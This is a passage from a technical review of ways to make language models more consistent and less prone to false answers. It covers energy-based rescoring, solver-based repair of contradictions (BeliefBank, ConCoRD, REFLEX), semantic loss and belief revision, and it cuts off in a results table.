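With one fake per real text, an energy of −2 means an 88% chance that the text is real, and an energy of 2 means a 12% chance. The normalizing constant Z doesn't appear in this probability, so ordinary classifier training is enough. The fakes have to be realistic, because a classifier learns little from fakes it can easily spot.

The choice of examples also determines what a low energy means. If the fakes are garbled sentences, the energy function learns to recognise fluent writing, and a fluent sentence with the wrong birthday gets a low energy. To learn to recognise true statements, it needs both true and false examples. BBox-Adapter, one of the methods Dai and Du describe, can use such examples. It trains a small energy model on top of a language model that developers can reach only through a company's interface. The good examples can be reference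 answers, and the bad ones are the language model's own answers.

### Rescoring a language model's answers

BBox-Adapter keeps the language model and uses the energy to correct its preferences. If the language model gives answer x a probability of p₀(x), the corrected probability is proportional to

p₀(x) · e^(−E(x)/T)

Suppose the language model prefers answer A to answer B, but A has the higher energy. At T = 1, the calculation is:

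| Answer | Model probability | Energy | e^(−E) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 2 | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.243 | 0.75 |

The preference reverses, and it does so more strongly at T = 0.5, where B gets 93%. At T = 4 the energies have less influence, and A stays ahead with 51%. Dai and Du point out that the temperature limits how far an inaccurate score can move the system from the original model, so a developer who doubts the energy function should keep T high.

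In practice, the system can draw ten answers from the language model and pick one with probability proportional to e^(−E/T). The language model's own probabilities still affect the result, because more likely answers appear more often among the ten. Rescoring can't select a true answer that the language model never generates.

The same formula appeared in training models against documents, where the ideal new probability was the original one times e^(r/β). The energy there is minus the reward r, and β is the temperature. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes this kind of reinforcement learning as copying an energy-based model into a token-by-token one. Training does this work once and avoids the extra computation that rescoring adds to every answer.

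An energy can also come from the language model alone. Dai and Du describe how Karan and Du raised a base model's probability for each whole answer to a power and sampled from the result. On reasoning problems in the subject used for reinforcement learning, this was about as accurate as the reinforcement learning itself. The method makes likely answers likelier, which helps when the model's most likely answer is usually right. But if a model gives a misconception 60% and the truth 40%, raising both to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to 100% gives the misconception 84%.

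An energy based on a rule has a similar limit. If the rule only requires Curie's age to match her birth year, the false pair "1863" and "40" gets the same low energy as the true pair. A low energy indicates truth only if the energy function was trained on something tied to truth, such as verified answers or documents.

### From classifiers to reasoning

Early work used energies to make models' confidence better match their accuracy. In *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2021) started from RoBERTa, a model that classifies text but doesn't generate it. They trained it to classify inputs and, at the same time, to distinguish real inputs from fakes. Their first fakes, written freely by GPT-2, were too easy to spot, so they hid 40% of the words in real sentences and had GPT-2 write complete sentences from what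 remained.

Average calibration error on the GLUE language tests fell from 0.102 to between 0.063 and 0.073, depending on the energy function, with almost no loss of accuracy. He et al. suggest that the model becomes more cautious about unusual inputs. For one sarcastic film review, its confidence in its verdict fell from 99.4% to 65.5%. This pattern didn't appear on every dataset. An older method that rescales confidence after training reduced calibration error further, to 0.052, when it had extra labelled examples.

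*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that uses energy to generate text, still one token at a time. For each token, the model starts with a random guess at the probabilities of all possible next tokens, computes the energy of that guess given the preceding text, and adjusts the guess over several steps to lower that energy. Training compares the final guess with the token that actually came next. The model can take more steps on a hard token, or try several starting guesses and keep the result with the lowest energy.

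The table compares the perplexity (lower is better) of small models trained from scratch. SQuAD contains questions about passages of text, and the task in the last column is to close nested brackets correctly.

| Model | Training text | GSM8K (maths) | SQuAD | BigBench maths | Brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 31.4 | 49.6 | 52.3 | 79.8 | 131.5 |
| Energy-based | 33.4 | 43.3 | 53.1 | 72.6 | 125.3 |

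The energy-based model did better than the ordinary transformer on maths and brackets but slightly worse on SQuAD, the test closest to factual questions. Extra computation for each token improved its perplexity by up to 29%, while the ordinary transformer cannot use extra computation on a single token. The energy stayed high on hard-to-predict tokens such as "fox" and dropped quickly on "the". High energy is a sign of uncertainty about the next word, but like ordinary token probabilities, it mixes doubt about facts with doubt about phrasing.

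In November 2025, Chen, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Think Consistently, Reason Efficiently*, applied energies to reasoning. A small assistant model writes a few "thoughts" as lists of numbers instead of words. A small energy network adjusts them with three Langevin steps, and a larger language model, which training leaves unchanged, reads them and writes out its reasoning and answer. Training aims to give coherent thoughts a lower energy than implausible ones by a set margin. (The paper's formula has the two energies the wrong way round for this purpose.)

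The table gives average accuracy in per cent on five tests: three of maths, one of common sense and one of symbolic reasoning. When a model makes ten attempts at a question, its most common answer counts. SoftCoT uses the same kind of thoughts without the energy network.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, one attempt | Llama, ten attempts | Qwen3-8B, one attempt | Qwen3, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
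| Ordinary written reasoning | 68.2 | 75.7 | 80.8 | 83.3 |
| SoftCoT | 70.5 | 76.9 | 82.1 | 84.2 |
| With energy network | 72.5 | 76.9 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

(These averages come from the individual scores, because some of the printed averages don't match them.)

With Llama, the energy network raised SoftCoT's accuracy by 2 points on a single attempt but did not improve it on ten attempts. Voting over ten attempts at ordinary written reasoning scored 3 points higher than a single attempt with the network, though it takes far more computation. With Qwen3, most of the gain came from one maths test, AQuA, where accuracy rose by 11 points. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions draw on general knowledge, the gains were 0.5 and 0.8 points.

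The paper also reports a higher "consistency rate", which is accuracy with one attempt divided by accuracy with ten. It doesn't count contradictions, and a model that gave the same wrong answers every time could score 100%. The "calibration" in the paper's subtitle means adjusting the thoughts, not the stated confidence.

### Systems on sale, and what they were tested on

Logical Intelligence, an American company, sells an energy-based system called Kona as a more dependable alternative to language models. Its *Kona 1.0* page advertises "Certainty, Not Probability" and describes Kona as a layer that decides which actions software may take. In a December 2025 release carried by SpaceDaily, the company said that language models "frequently hallucinate", whereas its own models search for correct solutions.

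The tests Logical Intelligence describes are mainly of logic. Its *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) compares Kona with language models on Sudoku, and the company planned demonstrations of chess and Go. It also reported that another tool, Aleph, scored 76% on a benchmark of Putnam competition mathematics. The company's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning* adds that Kona can score an unfinished chain of reasoning and locate the step that breaks a rule, which would be useful for finding contradictions.

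Sudoku suits this approach unusually well because the rules and the printed digits determine the solution, so a grid that breaks no rule is correct. Dai and Du describe similar successes by Oarga and Du, who trained energies on single constraints, such as the rule that one row of a chessboard must hold exactly one queen. Adding these energies together let them solve larger puzzles than any in training, and on most of their benchmarks their method beat solvers that had learned from whole problems. Weighted constraint solvers also minimise an energy, which is the sum of the penalties for broken rules. No comparable rules determine a person's birthday, so only a record of the birth can show which date is right.

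### Do errors compound from token to token?

A well-known argument for replacing language models comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. He has an interest in the question, since Logical Intelligence announced in January 2026 that he was joining its leadership. In talks since 2023, he has argued that each token has some probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones. If there is no way back, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

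(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that an answer contains no errors is 37% at 100 tokens and 0.7% at 500. LeCun concludes that long answers from token-by-token models are bound to go wrong.

The formula assumes that every token has the same, independent risk of error. But in "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw on 7 November 1867", a model is much more likely to get the date wrong than "was born in". An answer of 500 tokens may contain only a dozen risky choices. Errors also depend on one another. Fan and colleagues found that models repeat some of their faulty references later in a conversation. This makes a bad answer worse, but it also concentrates the errors, so the same number of errors spoils fewer answers.

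The assumption that errors are permanent matters even more. Suppose a model that has gone wrong notices and recovers with probability c at each token. The probability that it is on the right track then settles at

c / (e + c)

With e = 1% and c = 5%, this is 83%, whether the answer has 500 tokens or 5,000. Reasoning models can recover because they write drafts before they answer. But recovery depends on detecting the error, and a model is unlikely to detect a misconception to which it assigns high probability. Recovery also comes too late if the user has already read the error, such as a false date in a biography.

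LeCun is right that errors can build on each other. In *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) explain that during ordinary training a model always predicts the next token of a correct text, so it never learns to handle its own mistakes. They train the model on text it has generated itself and reward it for matching the overall statistics of reference texts. In their experiments, this matched the accuracy of reinforcement learning with automatic checks, without a checker. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) also used an energy function to reduce this problem and the incoherence it causes. Both methods still generate text token by token, so the weakness lies at least partly in the training.

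Changing the architecture wouldn't help with missing facts. If an answer needs 20 independent facts and the model has a 95% chance of having learned each one, it gets all 20 right 36% of the time, even if it generates the whole answer at once.

### Token-by-token models as energy-based models

Another reply to LeCun is that the two kinds of model are mathematically equivalent. Any token-by-token model is an energy-based one, because multiplying its token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, and the negative logarithm of that probability is an energy, with Z = 1.

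The reverse also holds. Blondel and colleagues prove that any energy function over texts of limited length has an exact token-by-token counterpart. The score of a next token y after the text s is

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s followed by y)

where r is the token's own contribution to the score of the whole answer (minus its energy), and V is the logarithm of the total weight of all possible continuations. When y ends the answer, there is no V term. In the example with tokens A and B, V is log 0.4 after A and log 0.6 after B. A model that samples A 40% of the time and then samples a completion produces every whole answer with exactly the right probability. Choosing one token at a time therefore doesn't prevent a model from taking the rest of the answer into account.

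The proof assumes a network that can represent any function, but real networks only approximate V. Dai and Du reach the same equivalence and point out that even a simple energy can require very complicated next-token probabilities, because each one has to sum over every possible continuation. In Sudoku, checking a full grid is easy, but a model must in effect solve the puzzle to give the right probability for the first empty square. Dai and Du still consider language the best case for the token-by-token approach, since text has a natural order and transformers are flexible enough to learn complicated sums. The equivalence refutes the claim that token-by-token models must fail in principle, but it doesn't show how well any particular model plans ahead.

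### What energy-based scoring assumes, costs and achieves

The method assumes that low energy corresponds to correctness. This holds for puzzles with complete rules, but in other cases it depends on the training examples. Rescoring also assumes that at least one of the language model's samples is a good answer.

These methods vary widely in how much computation they need. Rescoring ten samples takes about ten times as much generation as answering once, plus the scoring. He and colleagues mostly used eight fake texts for every real one in training, but their method adds no computation when the model classifies. Chen, Cui and colleagues train only a small energy network and the layer that connects the two language models, and add three short steps per answer. Energy-Based Transformers need training from scratch, and according to *Transformers Energized*, they took about ten times as much computation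 as ordinary transformers to reach the same perplexity.

Energy-based methods reduced calibration error by about 0.03 to 0.04 on classification tasks, lowered perplexity on three of four tests, and raised single-attempt accuracy on reasoning problems by 2 to 3 points. None of these results is a hallucination rate. Nearly all the evidence for energy-based systems comes from classification, next-word prediction, mathematics and puzzles. On the two tests closest to factual questions, results were slightly worse for SQuAD and less than one point better for StrategyQA.

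## Repairing contradictions with a logical solver

No complete set of rules covers facts about the world, but people can write down some rules, such as that nothing is both a bird and a fish. A program called a constraint solver can then look for the set of answers that breaks as few of these rules as possible while changing the model's original answers as little as possible. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) built such a system around Macaw, a small question-answering model.

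### How BeliefBank stores and repairs answers

BeliefBank keeps the model's yes-or-no answers in a store outside the model. It uses three definitions:

- A belief is a sentence, a label (true or false) and a weight between 0 and 1, which comes from the model's confidence. An example is ("a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9).
- A constraint is an if-then rule about the labels of two sentences, with its own weight. An example is "if X is a dog, X has a tail", with a weight of 0.8.
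- Consistency is the share of applicable constraints that the store satisfies. A constraint is applicable if the store agrees with its "if" part, and satisfied if the store also agrees with its "then" part.

Each answer and each constraint has a weight. The solver can overrule an answer or violate a constraint, but each time it does, it adds that weight to a total penalty, or energy. Finding the labels with the lowest energy is a weighted MaxSAT problem.

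Suppose the model outputs that a swallow is a bird, with confidence 0.9, and that it is a fish, with confidence 0.7, while a constraint with a weight of 0.95 forbids both from being true.

| Solver's choice | Cost | Cost if the two confidences are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both answers | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Drop "bird" | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Drop "fish" | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Drop both | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Dropping "fish" has the lowest penalty and is correct. If the confidences were swapped, the solver would drop "bird", making the model's answers consistent but wrong. If the constraint had a weight of only 0.6, the solver would leave the contradiction in place.

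Related answers can help the solver make the right choice in the swapped case. Suppose the model also says that a swallow has feathers (0.8), and another constraint (0.9) says that fish have none. Dropping "bird" now carries a penalty of at least 1.5, because "feathers" must be dropped too, while the penalty for dropping "fish" is still 0.9. The solver in effect takes a weighted vote among connected answers, which corrects isolated errors but can also reject a correct answer.

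Kassner and colleagues saw the solver both correct errors and introduce them. Macaw had answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. The solver rejected "vertebrate" because rejecting "plant" would have clashed with "a pine is a tree" and several other answers. But it also changed "a rat is not a cat" to "a rat is a cat", because rats have tails and catch mice, and many weak constraints like these together outweighed the strong one against it.

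### Did consistency make Macaw more accurate?

Kassner and colleagues took most of their 2,612 constraints from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and removed incorrect ones by hand. They tested the system on 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants. Because most of the statements are false, they measured accuracy by F1, which combines the percentage of statements the model calls true that are true with the percentage of true statements it recognises. Macaw recognised about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it called true were correct, and its errors included "a poodle is a bathroom".

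| | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| With reminders | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| With solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| With both | 86.6 | 97.0 |

The system adds three earlier answers to the prompt as reminders with each new question. For example, Macaw answered that a swallow has gills, but answered correctly when the prompt included "a swallow is not a fish".

Making the answers consistent also made more of them correct in this experiment, because the constraints were true statements from outside the model and ruled out many of its false claims. But the test favoured the solver. Kassner and colleagues labelled only some of the statements by hand and inferred the other labels from the same constraints. If a constraint is false for some animal, the solver's wrong answer can match a wrong label and be counted as correct.

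### Constraints written by models

Writing constraints by hand is slow. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) describes ConCoRD, a system that gets them from a second model, which estimates whether one statement implies or contradicts another. ConCoRD collects candidate answers to several questions and picks one for each. In its basic form, the score for a set of answers is the product of their odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by (1 − r) for every relation the set breaks, where p is the probability of an answer and r is the second model's confidence in the relation.

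In one example from the ConCoRD paper, a model's top answer is Tbilisi for both the capital of Georgia and the capital of Afghanistan. Suppose it gives Tbilisi a probability of 0.8 for Georgia, and gives Tbilisi 0.5 and Kabul 0.4 for Afghanistan. The second model gives a 90% probability that Tbilisi can't be the capital of both. ConCoRD multiplies the odds of the chosen answers, and multiplies by 0.1 if they contradict each other. Answering Tbilisi twice scores 4 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.4, while Tbilisi and Kabul score 4 × 0.67 = 2.7, so ConCoRD changes the second answer to Kabul. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, which a MaxSAT solver can handle.

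On BeliefBank's data, ConCoRD raised Macaw's F1 from 83.1 to 91.4 and its consistency from 83.5% to 92.0%. Macaw's starting scores differ from those in the 2021 study, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. With BeliefBank's own constraints instead of the estimated ones, F1 reached only 86.2. This suggests that the solver's gains aren't due only to the labels and constraints coming from the same source.

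ConCoRD helped less on harder questions. Mitchell and colleagues also tested it on Natural Questions, adding a sentence from a relevant document to each question as a fixed fact. One model's score rose from 31.4 to 32.8. Always choosing the best of the model's four candidate answers would have scored 39.3, and a solver can't exceed that because, like energy-based rescoring, it can't pick an answer the model never proposed.

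*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, a system in which the language model generates its own rules. For each possible answer, REFLEX prompts the model for statements that together imply it. It then checks whether the model labels those statements, and the step from them to the answer, as true, and prompts it for reasons for each statement in turn. REFLEX also adds the negation of every statement, with a rule that exactly one of the two should be true. The resulting graphs averaged more than 350 nodes per question.

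On three sets of multiple-choice questions, consistency rose from 86–88% to 96–97%, but accuracy changed by −0.2 to +1.0 points. In one case, the model had correctly labeled as false the statement that river deltas always provide fresh water. But it had also labeled as true the statements that deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs always provide fresh water, so the solver changed the correct answer to a wrong one.

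Kassner and colleagues reviewed 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. About 30% of them lacked an important rule, another 30% involved false beliefs that the solver didn't correct, and about 10% involved bad rules. One bad rule was that if some people don't mind not moving for an hour, and breathing is a kind of movement, then some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.

BeliefBank's constraints supplied knowledge that Macaw had failed to use, whereas REFLEX's rules came from the same model that made the errors. That probably explains much of the difference in accuracy, although REFLEX also used a larger model and different questions.

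### Coherence-driven inference

Strict if-then rules suit animals better than legal or political arguments, in which statements support each other to varying degrees. Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, has a language model extract the main statements from an argument and rate how consistent each related pair is. After rescaling, the ratings run from −1 for a contradiction to 1 for full agreement. A solver then divides the statements into an accepted set and a rejected set, so as to maximise

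coherence = −(sum of the ratings of all pairs that the division separates)

Suppose statements a and b support each other (+1) and c contradicts both (−1 each). Separating c from a and b scores 2, while every other division, including accepting all three, scores 0.

The formula gives the same score if we accept c and reject a and b. Coherence can therefore be used to separate the two sides of an argument, but choosing between them requires an outside fact or a person's judgement. One of Huntsman's examples is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 US Supreme Court case on school segregation. The best division put three statements by the lawyer defending segregation on his opponent's side, including one that the "separate but equal" doctrine might not be valid. The outside fact was evidence that segregation harmed Black children, which came from a psychological test with dolls.

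Huntsman presents four such arguments as illustrations, without an accuracy score. The main novelty is the automation. According to *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference* (2025), researchers had almost always built these graphs by hand, and models optimised for reasoning can now reconstruct them from text with promising results.

### Logic-based systems of 2026

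Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, apply the idea to much larger models. Each of their tests has a case file, such as the rules for booking meeting rooms, and about five related questions. For each question, the model labels a statement as true, false or undetermined given the file. It also translates each answer into a logical formula, and a solver checks whether the formulas and the file can all be true together. If they can't, the solver identifies a group of conflicting formulas, and the model revises its latest answer, or earlier ones if necessary.

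The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1. A set is consistent if all its answers fit together and fit the file.

| Method | Accuracy | Consistent sets | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 80% | 56% | 1.00 |
| Written reasoning | 84% | 60% | 1.16 |
| Majority of 20 attempts | 86% | 63% | 2.75 |
| Solver check only | 82% | 88% | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 85% | 94% | 1.55 |

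Voting gave the most accurate answers, but more than a third of the sets still contained a contradiction. The solver nearly matched that accuracy in much less time and removed most of the contradictions. The share of "unknown" answers hardly changed, so the improvement didn't come from giving that answer more often, which would avoid contradictions because it commits the model to nothing. The solver checks only the formulas, so the 94% figure depends on the translations, about 93% of which were correct in a manual check.

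Other recent systems divide the work between the language model and the solver differently. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach language models to call solvers as tools, which substantially improves their results on logic problems. In Logitext, the system presented in *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026), the solver proposes true or false values and a language model tries to write text that fits them. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a solver checks AI agents' statements, and a language model explains any contradiction in ordinary language so that the agent can revise its statements.

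### Bad constraints and large problems

Language models can now write constraints quickly, but not always well. *LLM+Graph@VLDB'2025 Workshop Summary* (2026) reports a talk by the database researcher Angela Bonifati on using language models to fix inconsistent databases of linked facts. The models' repairs were often in a valid format but seldom correct, and existing methods for generating rules produced many that were redundant or meaningless. Bonifati concluded that people still need to be involved. A small trial with BeliefBank suggests that even a little human help is useful. A person corrected an average of six false beliefs after the first tenth of the questions, and final F1 and consistency each rose by 2 points beyond the direct effect of those corrections.

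A bad constraint can do more damage than a bad answer because it applies to many statements. "If X is a bird, X can fly" counts against correct answers about penguins, ostriches and kiwis, and each answer the solver changes can trigger other constraints. A low weight limits the damage, but it also weakens the constraint where it is right.

The search gets harder as the store grows. Twenty statements have about a million combinations of true and false, and 350 have about 10^105. Solvers rule out most combinations without trying them, but some problems still take too long. Salla and colleagues stop the solver after 30 seconds and fall back on "unknown". Finding the constraints also gets harder. Checking every pair requires 4,950 comparisons for 100 statements and 499,500 for 1,000. REFLEX avoids most of these by linking a statement only to its negation and to the reasons the model gives for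 it.

In all these repairs, the solver edits labels in a separate store and leaves the language model unchanged. Developers therefore need no training run and don't risk damaging the model's other abilities, but the model will repeat its original error if someone asks it directly. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) adds that a solver guarantees consistency only among the statements it handles in one run. To make a repair last, developers have to train the model, for example by fine-tuning it on a consistent subset of its answers.

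### Penalising contradictions or ruling them out

Calanzone and colleagues put the constraints into training instead. Their penalty, called the semantic loss, is

−ln(probability that the constraint holds)

If a model gives "a swallow is a bird" a probability of 0.9 and "a swallow is a fish" 0.7, and we treat the two as independent, the probability that both are true is 0.63. The constraint that they can't both be true therefore holds with probability 0.37, and the penalty is 0.99. Lowering either probability reduces the penalty, but lowering "fish" reduces it faster. If the two probabilities were swapped, training would push harder to lower "bird", even though it is the true statement, so the penalty has the same weakness as the solver. To counter this, Calanzone and colleagues also train on known facts.

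Macaw was trained on facts about seven animals and plants and tested on 85. It reached an F1 of 96 and a consistency of 99%, compared with an F1 of 91 and a consistency of 91% for ConCoRD, and took about a third less time at testing. The advantage over ordinary training was largest when few labelled facts were available. With 75% of the training facts, ordinary training reached an F1 of 97 and a consistency of 98%.

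A penalty makes contradictions less likely but does not rule them out, and reducing one kind can increase another. When Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B only on if-then rules, it satisfied 99% of the applicable ones. But it gave opposite answers to a statement and its negation, as consistency requires, for only 1% of statements, down from 34%. Training on both if-then and negation rules raised that share to 82%, but F1 was 75 instead of 98.

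In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) use scores of this kind to measure pretrained models, and show that the same scores can serve as training penalties. They adjust for chance, since "if A, then B" holds for three of the four combinations of true and false. A model that satisfies such a rule with a probability of 85% is therefore only 40% of the way from chance (75%) to perfect consistency. Current pretrained models did poorly on negation, mutually exclusive statements and consistency, and larger models satisfied some constraints less often than smaller ones.

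To guarantee that a constraint holds, a developer can build it into the network's output. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, do this with a final layer that computes

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q is the network's probability for a combination of labels y given the input x, c is 1 if the combination obeys the constraints and 0 if it doesn't, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For the swallow, the layer has this effect:

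| Combination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and fish | 63% | 0% |
| Bird only | 27% | 73% |
| Fish only | 7% | 19% |
| Neither | 3% | 8% |

This guarantee also covers inputs unlike any in training, but it doesn't make the answer true. If the two probabilities were swapped, "fish only" would get 73%. A wrong constraint is also more harmful here than in BeliefBank, because no evidence can outweigh it. For example, a layer that enforced "every bird can fly" could never classify a penguin as a bird that can't fly.

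Ahmed and colleagues tested the layer on tasks with a fixed set of labels, such as finding a path across a map. A chatbot's answer has no such set, so someone would first have to translate its text into labels. The layer's running time is proportional to the size of the network of sums and products that represents the constraints, and complicated constraints can require a very large network.

### What solver repair assumes, costs and achieves

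Solver repair assumes that the constraints are mostly true and that wrong answers have lower confidence scores or less support from other answers than right ones. It also needs statements that software can label true or false, which is easy for "a swallow is a bird" but much harder for a paragraph of advice.

Using the solver doesn't require training the language model, though developers usually tune the solver's weights on some labelled examples. Finding or translating constraints and solving them adds computation to each answer. Salla and colleagues found that checking and repair added 44% to 58% to the running time, depending on the model. The semantic loss moves the extra computation to training. Calanzone and colleagues trained Macaw this way on a single A30 processor.

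Consistency rose in every test, by 8 to 38 points, though the studies measured it differently. Accuracy rose by 16.5 points of F1 with BeliefBank's hand-checked constraints, 8 points of F1 with ConCoRD's estimated constraints, and 5 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 with a case file. It rose by at most 1 point when the model wrote its own rules. The tests used yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions and logic problems, and none measured how often a model hallucinates in free text.

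## Belief revision: changing what a model holds true when the evidence changes

The solvers in the previous section repair a fixed set of answers. When the evidence changes, for example because a court overrules a precedent, a journal retracts a paper, or a user corrects an earlier message, the model needs to change some of its answers and keep the others. Philosophers and computer scientists call this belief revision. A model's "belief" here is a statement it reliably treats as true, whether or not it has anything like an inner life.

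### The AGM theory

Most work on belief revision builds on a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, whose initials gave the AGM theory its name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), AGM treats beliefs as a set of sentences that includes all their logical consequences.

*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) gives an example with three beliefs: John was born in Portugal, Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and John and Pedro are compatriots. If compatriots are people born in the same country, Massaguassú must be in Portugal. AGM allows three kinds of change to a set of beliefs like this one.

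- Expansion adds a statement and removes nothing. If we learn that Pedro is a baker, we simply add that.
- Contraction removes a statement without adding its opposite. If the person who called the two men compatriots admits to guessing, we stop believing it, but we don't conclude that they come from different countries. Something else has to go as well, because the two birthplaces and "Massaguassú is in Portugal" would together imply that the men are compatriots. The obvious candidate is the belief about Massaguassú, which has lost its support.
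- Revision adds a statement and removes whatever conflicts with it. If we learn that Massaguassú is in Brazil, at least one of the three original beliefs must be false.

Revision combines the other two operations. For a belief set K and a new statement p,

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The formula first removes the belief that p is false, along with enough other beliefs that the remaining ones no longer imply it, and then adds p.

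Logic alone doesn't determine which of the three beliefs to give up, since dropping any one of them removes the contradiction. AGM therefore needs a ranking of beliefs by how much they explain and how useful they are, so that we give up the lowest-ranked first. If two options tie, we keep only the beliefs that both options would keep. For example, if we can't choose between dropping the belief about Pedro's birthplace and dropping the belief that the two are compatriots, we drop both and keep the belief about John's birthplace.

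The theory also sets conditions, called postulates, that every revision should meet. In plain words, the basic ones are:

- Success: the new statement is among the beliefs afterwards.
- Consistency: the new beliefs don't contradict each other, unless the new statement contradicts itself.
- Vacuity: if the new statement conflicts with nothing, no old belief goes.
- Inclusion: nothing appears that doesn't follow from the old beliefs and the new statement.
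- Closure: whatever follows from the new beliefs is also among them.
- Extensionality: two logically equivalent statements have the same effect.

Language models probably have trouble with the last of these, since Ganesh and colleagues found that rewording a question often changes a model's answer.

None of the AGM postulates mentions truth. A revision accepts the new statement even if it is false, and rearranges the other beliefs to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the field concentrates on consistency and leaves the search for true beliefs to other theories.

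Philosophers have argued most about a postulate for contraction called Recovery. It requires that removing a belief and then adding it back restores every belief lost in the removal. Suppose someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing she had any children. A reliable source later tells them that she had a child. Recovery would restore their beliefs that she had a son and that she had a daughter, although the only evidence for either was the novel.

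Suppose Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe has separate evidence about Smith's vote, while Bob believes only that she votes with her party. If both learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe should keep his belief about Smith and Bob should reverse his. This suggests that revising beliefs well requires keeping track of the reasons for them. Some versions of belief revision theory therefore store only independently held beliefs and derive the rest when needed. This is also more practical, because a set that contains all its logical consequences is infinite. Even so, AGM revision is intractable in the worst case, according to Almeida and Casals.

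### Degrees of belief

AGM treats a statement as either believed or not. Bayesian updating is the equivalent for degrees of belief, and most philosophers who work with probabilities take it as the standard. If h is a hypothesis and e is new evidence,

P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e)

P(h) is the probability of a hypothesis h before we see the evidence e, and P(h | e) is its probability afterwards. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that Massaguassú is in Brazil and an 80% chance that it is in Portugal. If someone then tells us that it is in Brazil, how much we should change these probabilities depends on who that person is.

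| Source | Chance of saying "Brazil" if true | Chance of saying "Brazil" if false | New probability of Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good atlas | 95% | 1% | 96% |
| Vague acquaintance | 70% | 30% | 37% |
| Someone who would say it anyway | 90% | 90% | 20% |

Only the ratio of the two chances matters. In the last row the ratio is one, so the statement carries no information, no matter how confidently the person makes it.

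### Revising an answer within a conversation

The easiest place to test revision is within a conversation, where researchers control the evidence. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, built a test called Belief-R from an experiment in psychology. The model reads that if a woman has an essay to finish she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to finish. It should conclude that she will study late. It then gets a third premise:

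- She will study late in the library if it stays open. Most people now withdraw the conclusion, because the library might be closed.
- She will study late in the library if she has textbooks to read. This is just another reason to study, so the conclusion stands.

Belief-R has 1,074 questions in which the conclusion should change and 670 in which it should stay the same. The main score averages accuracy on the two kinds. Of about 30 models, the best scored around 50%, although they reliably drew the original conclusion. Most of the smaller models almost never changed their answer. Models that did better on the first kind of question tended to do worse on the second. Asking for step-by-step reasoning barely helped.

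A score of 50% is poor because a program can reach it without using the third premise. A program that ignored that premise would get every "stay" question right and every "change" question wrong, and a program that always answered "she may or may not" would also average 50%.

However, some of the "errors" are defensible. The question asks what *necessarily* follows, and in strict logic the first two premises still imply that she will study late, even with the added premise about the library being open. The reference answers reflect how people usually read such sentences, and Wilie and colleagues kept only the questions on which at least four of five annotators agreed. The models, which include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, are also long out of date.

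In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (November 2026) tested what models do when a user withdraws a reason for an answer. They avoided the problem of interpretation by stating the rules outright. In their simplest task, the model has to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority, so the correct answer is B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The correct answer is still B, because B has the highest score. In other cases a different candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

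They ran this test and three others on ten openly available models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. bAbI tests whether a model can keep track of changing situations in short stories, and FOLIO and ProofWriter test logical inference. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with and without a short written explanation before the second answer.

| Test | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay | Same, with reasoning | Answer should change | Same, with reasoning |
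|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
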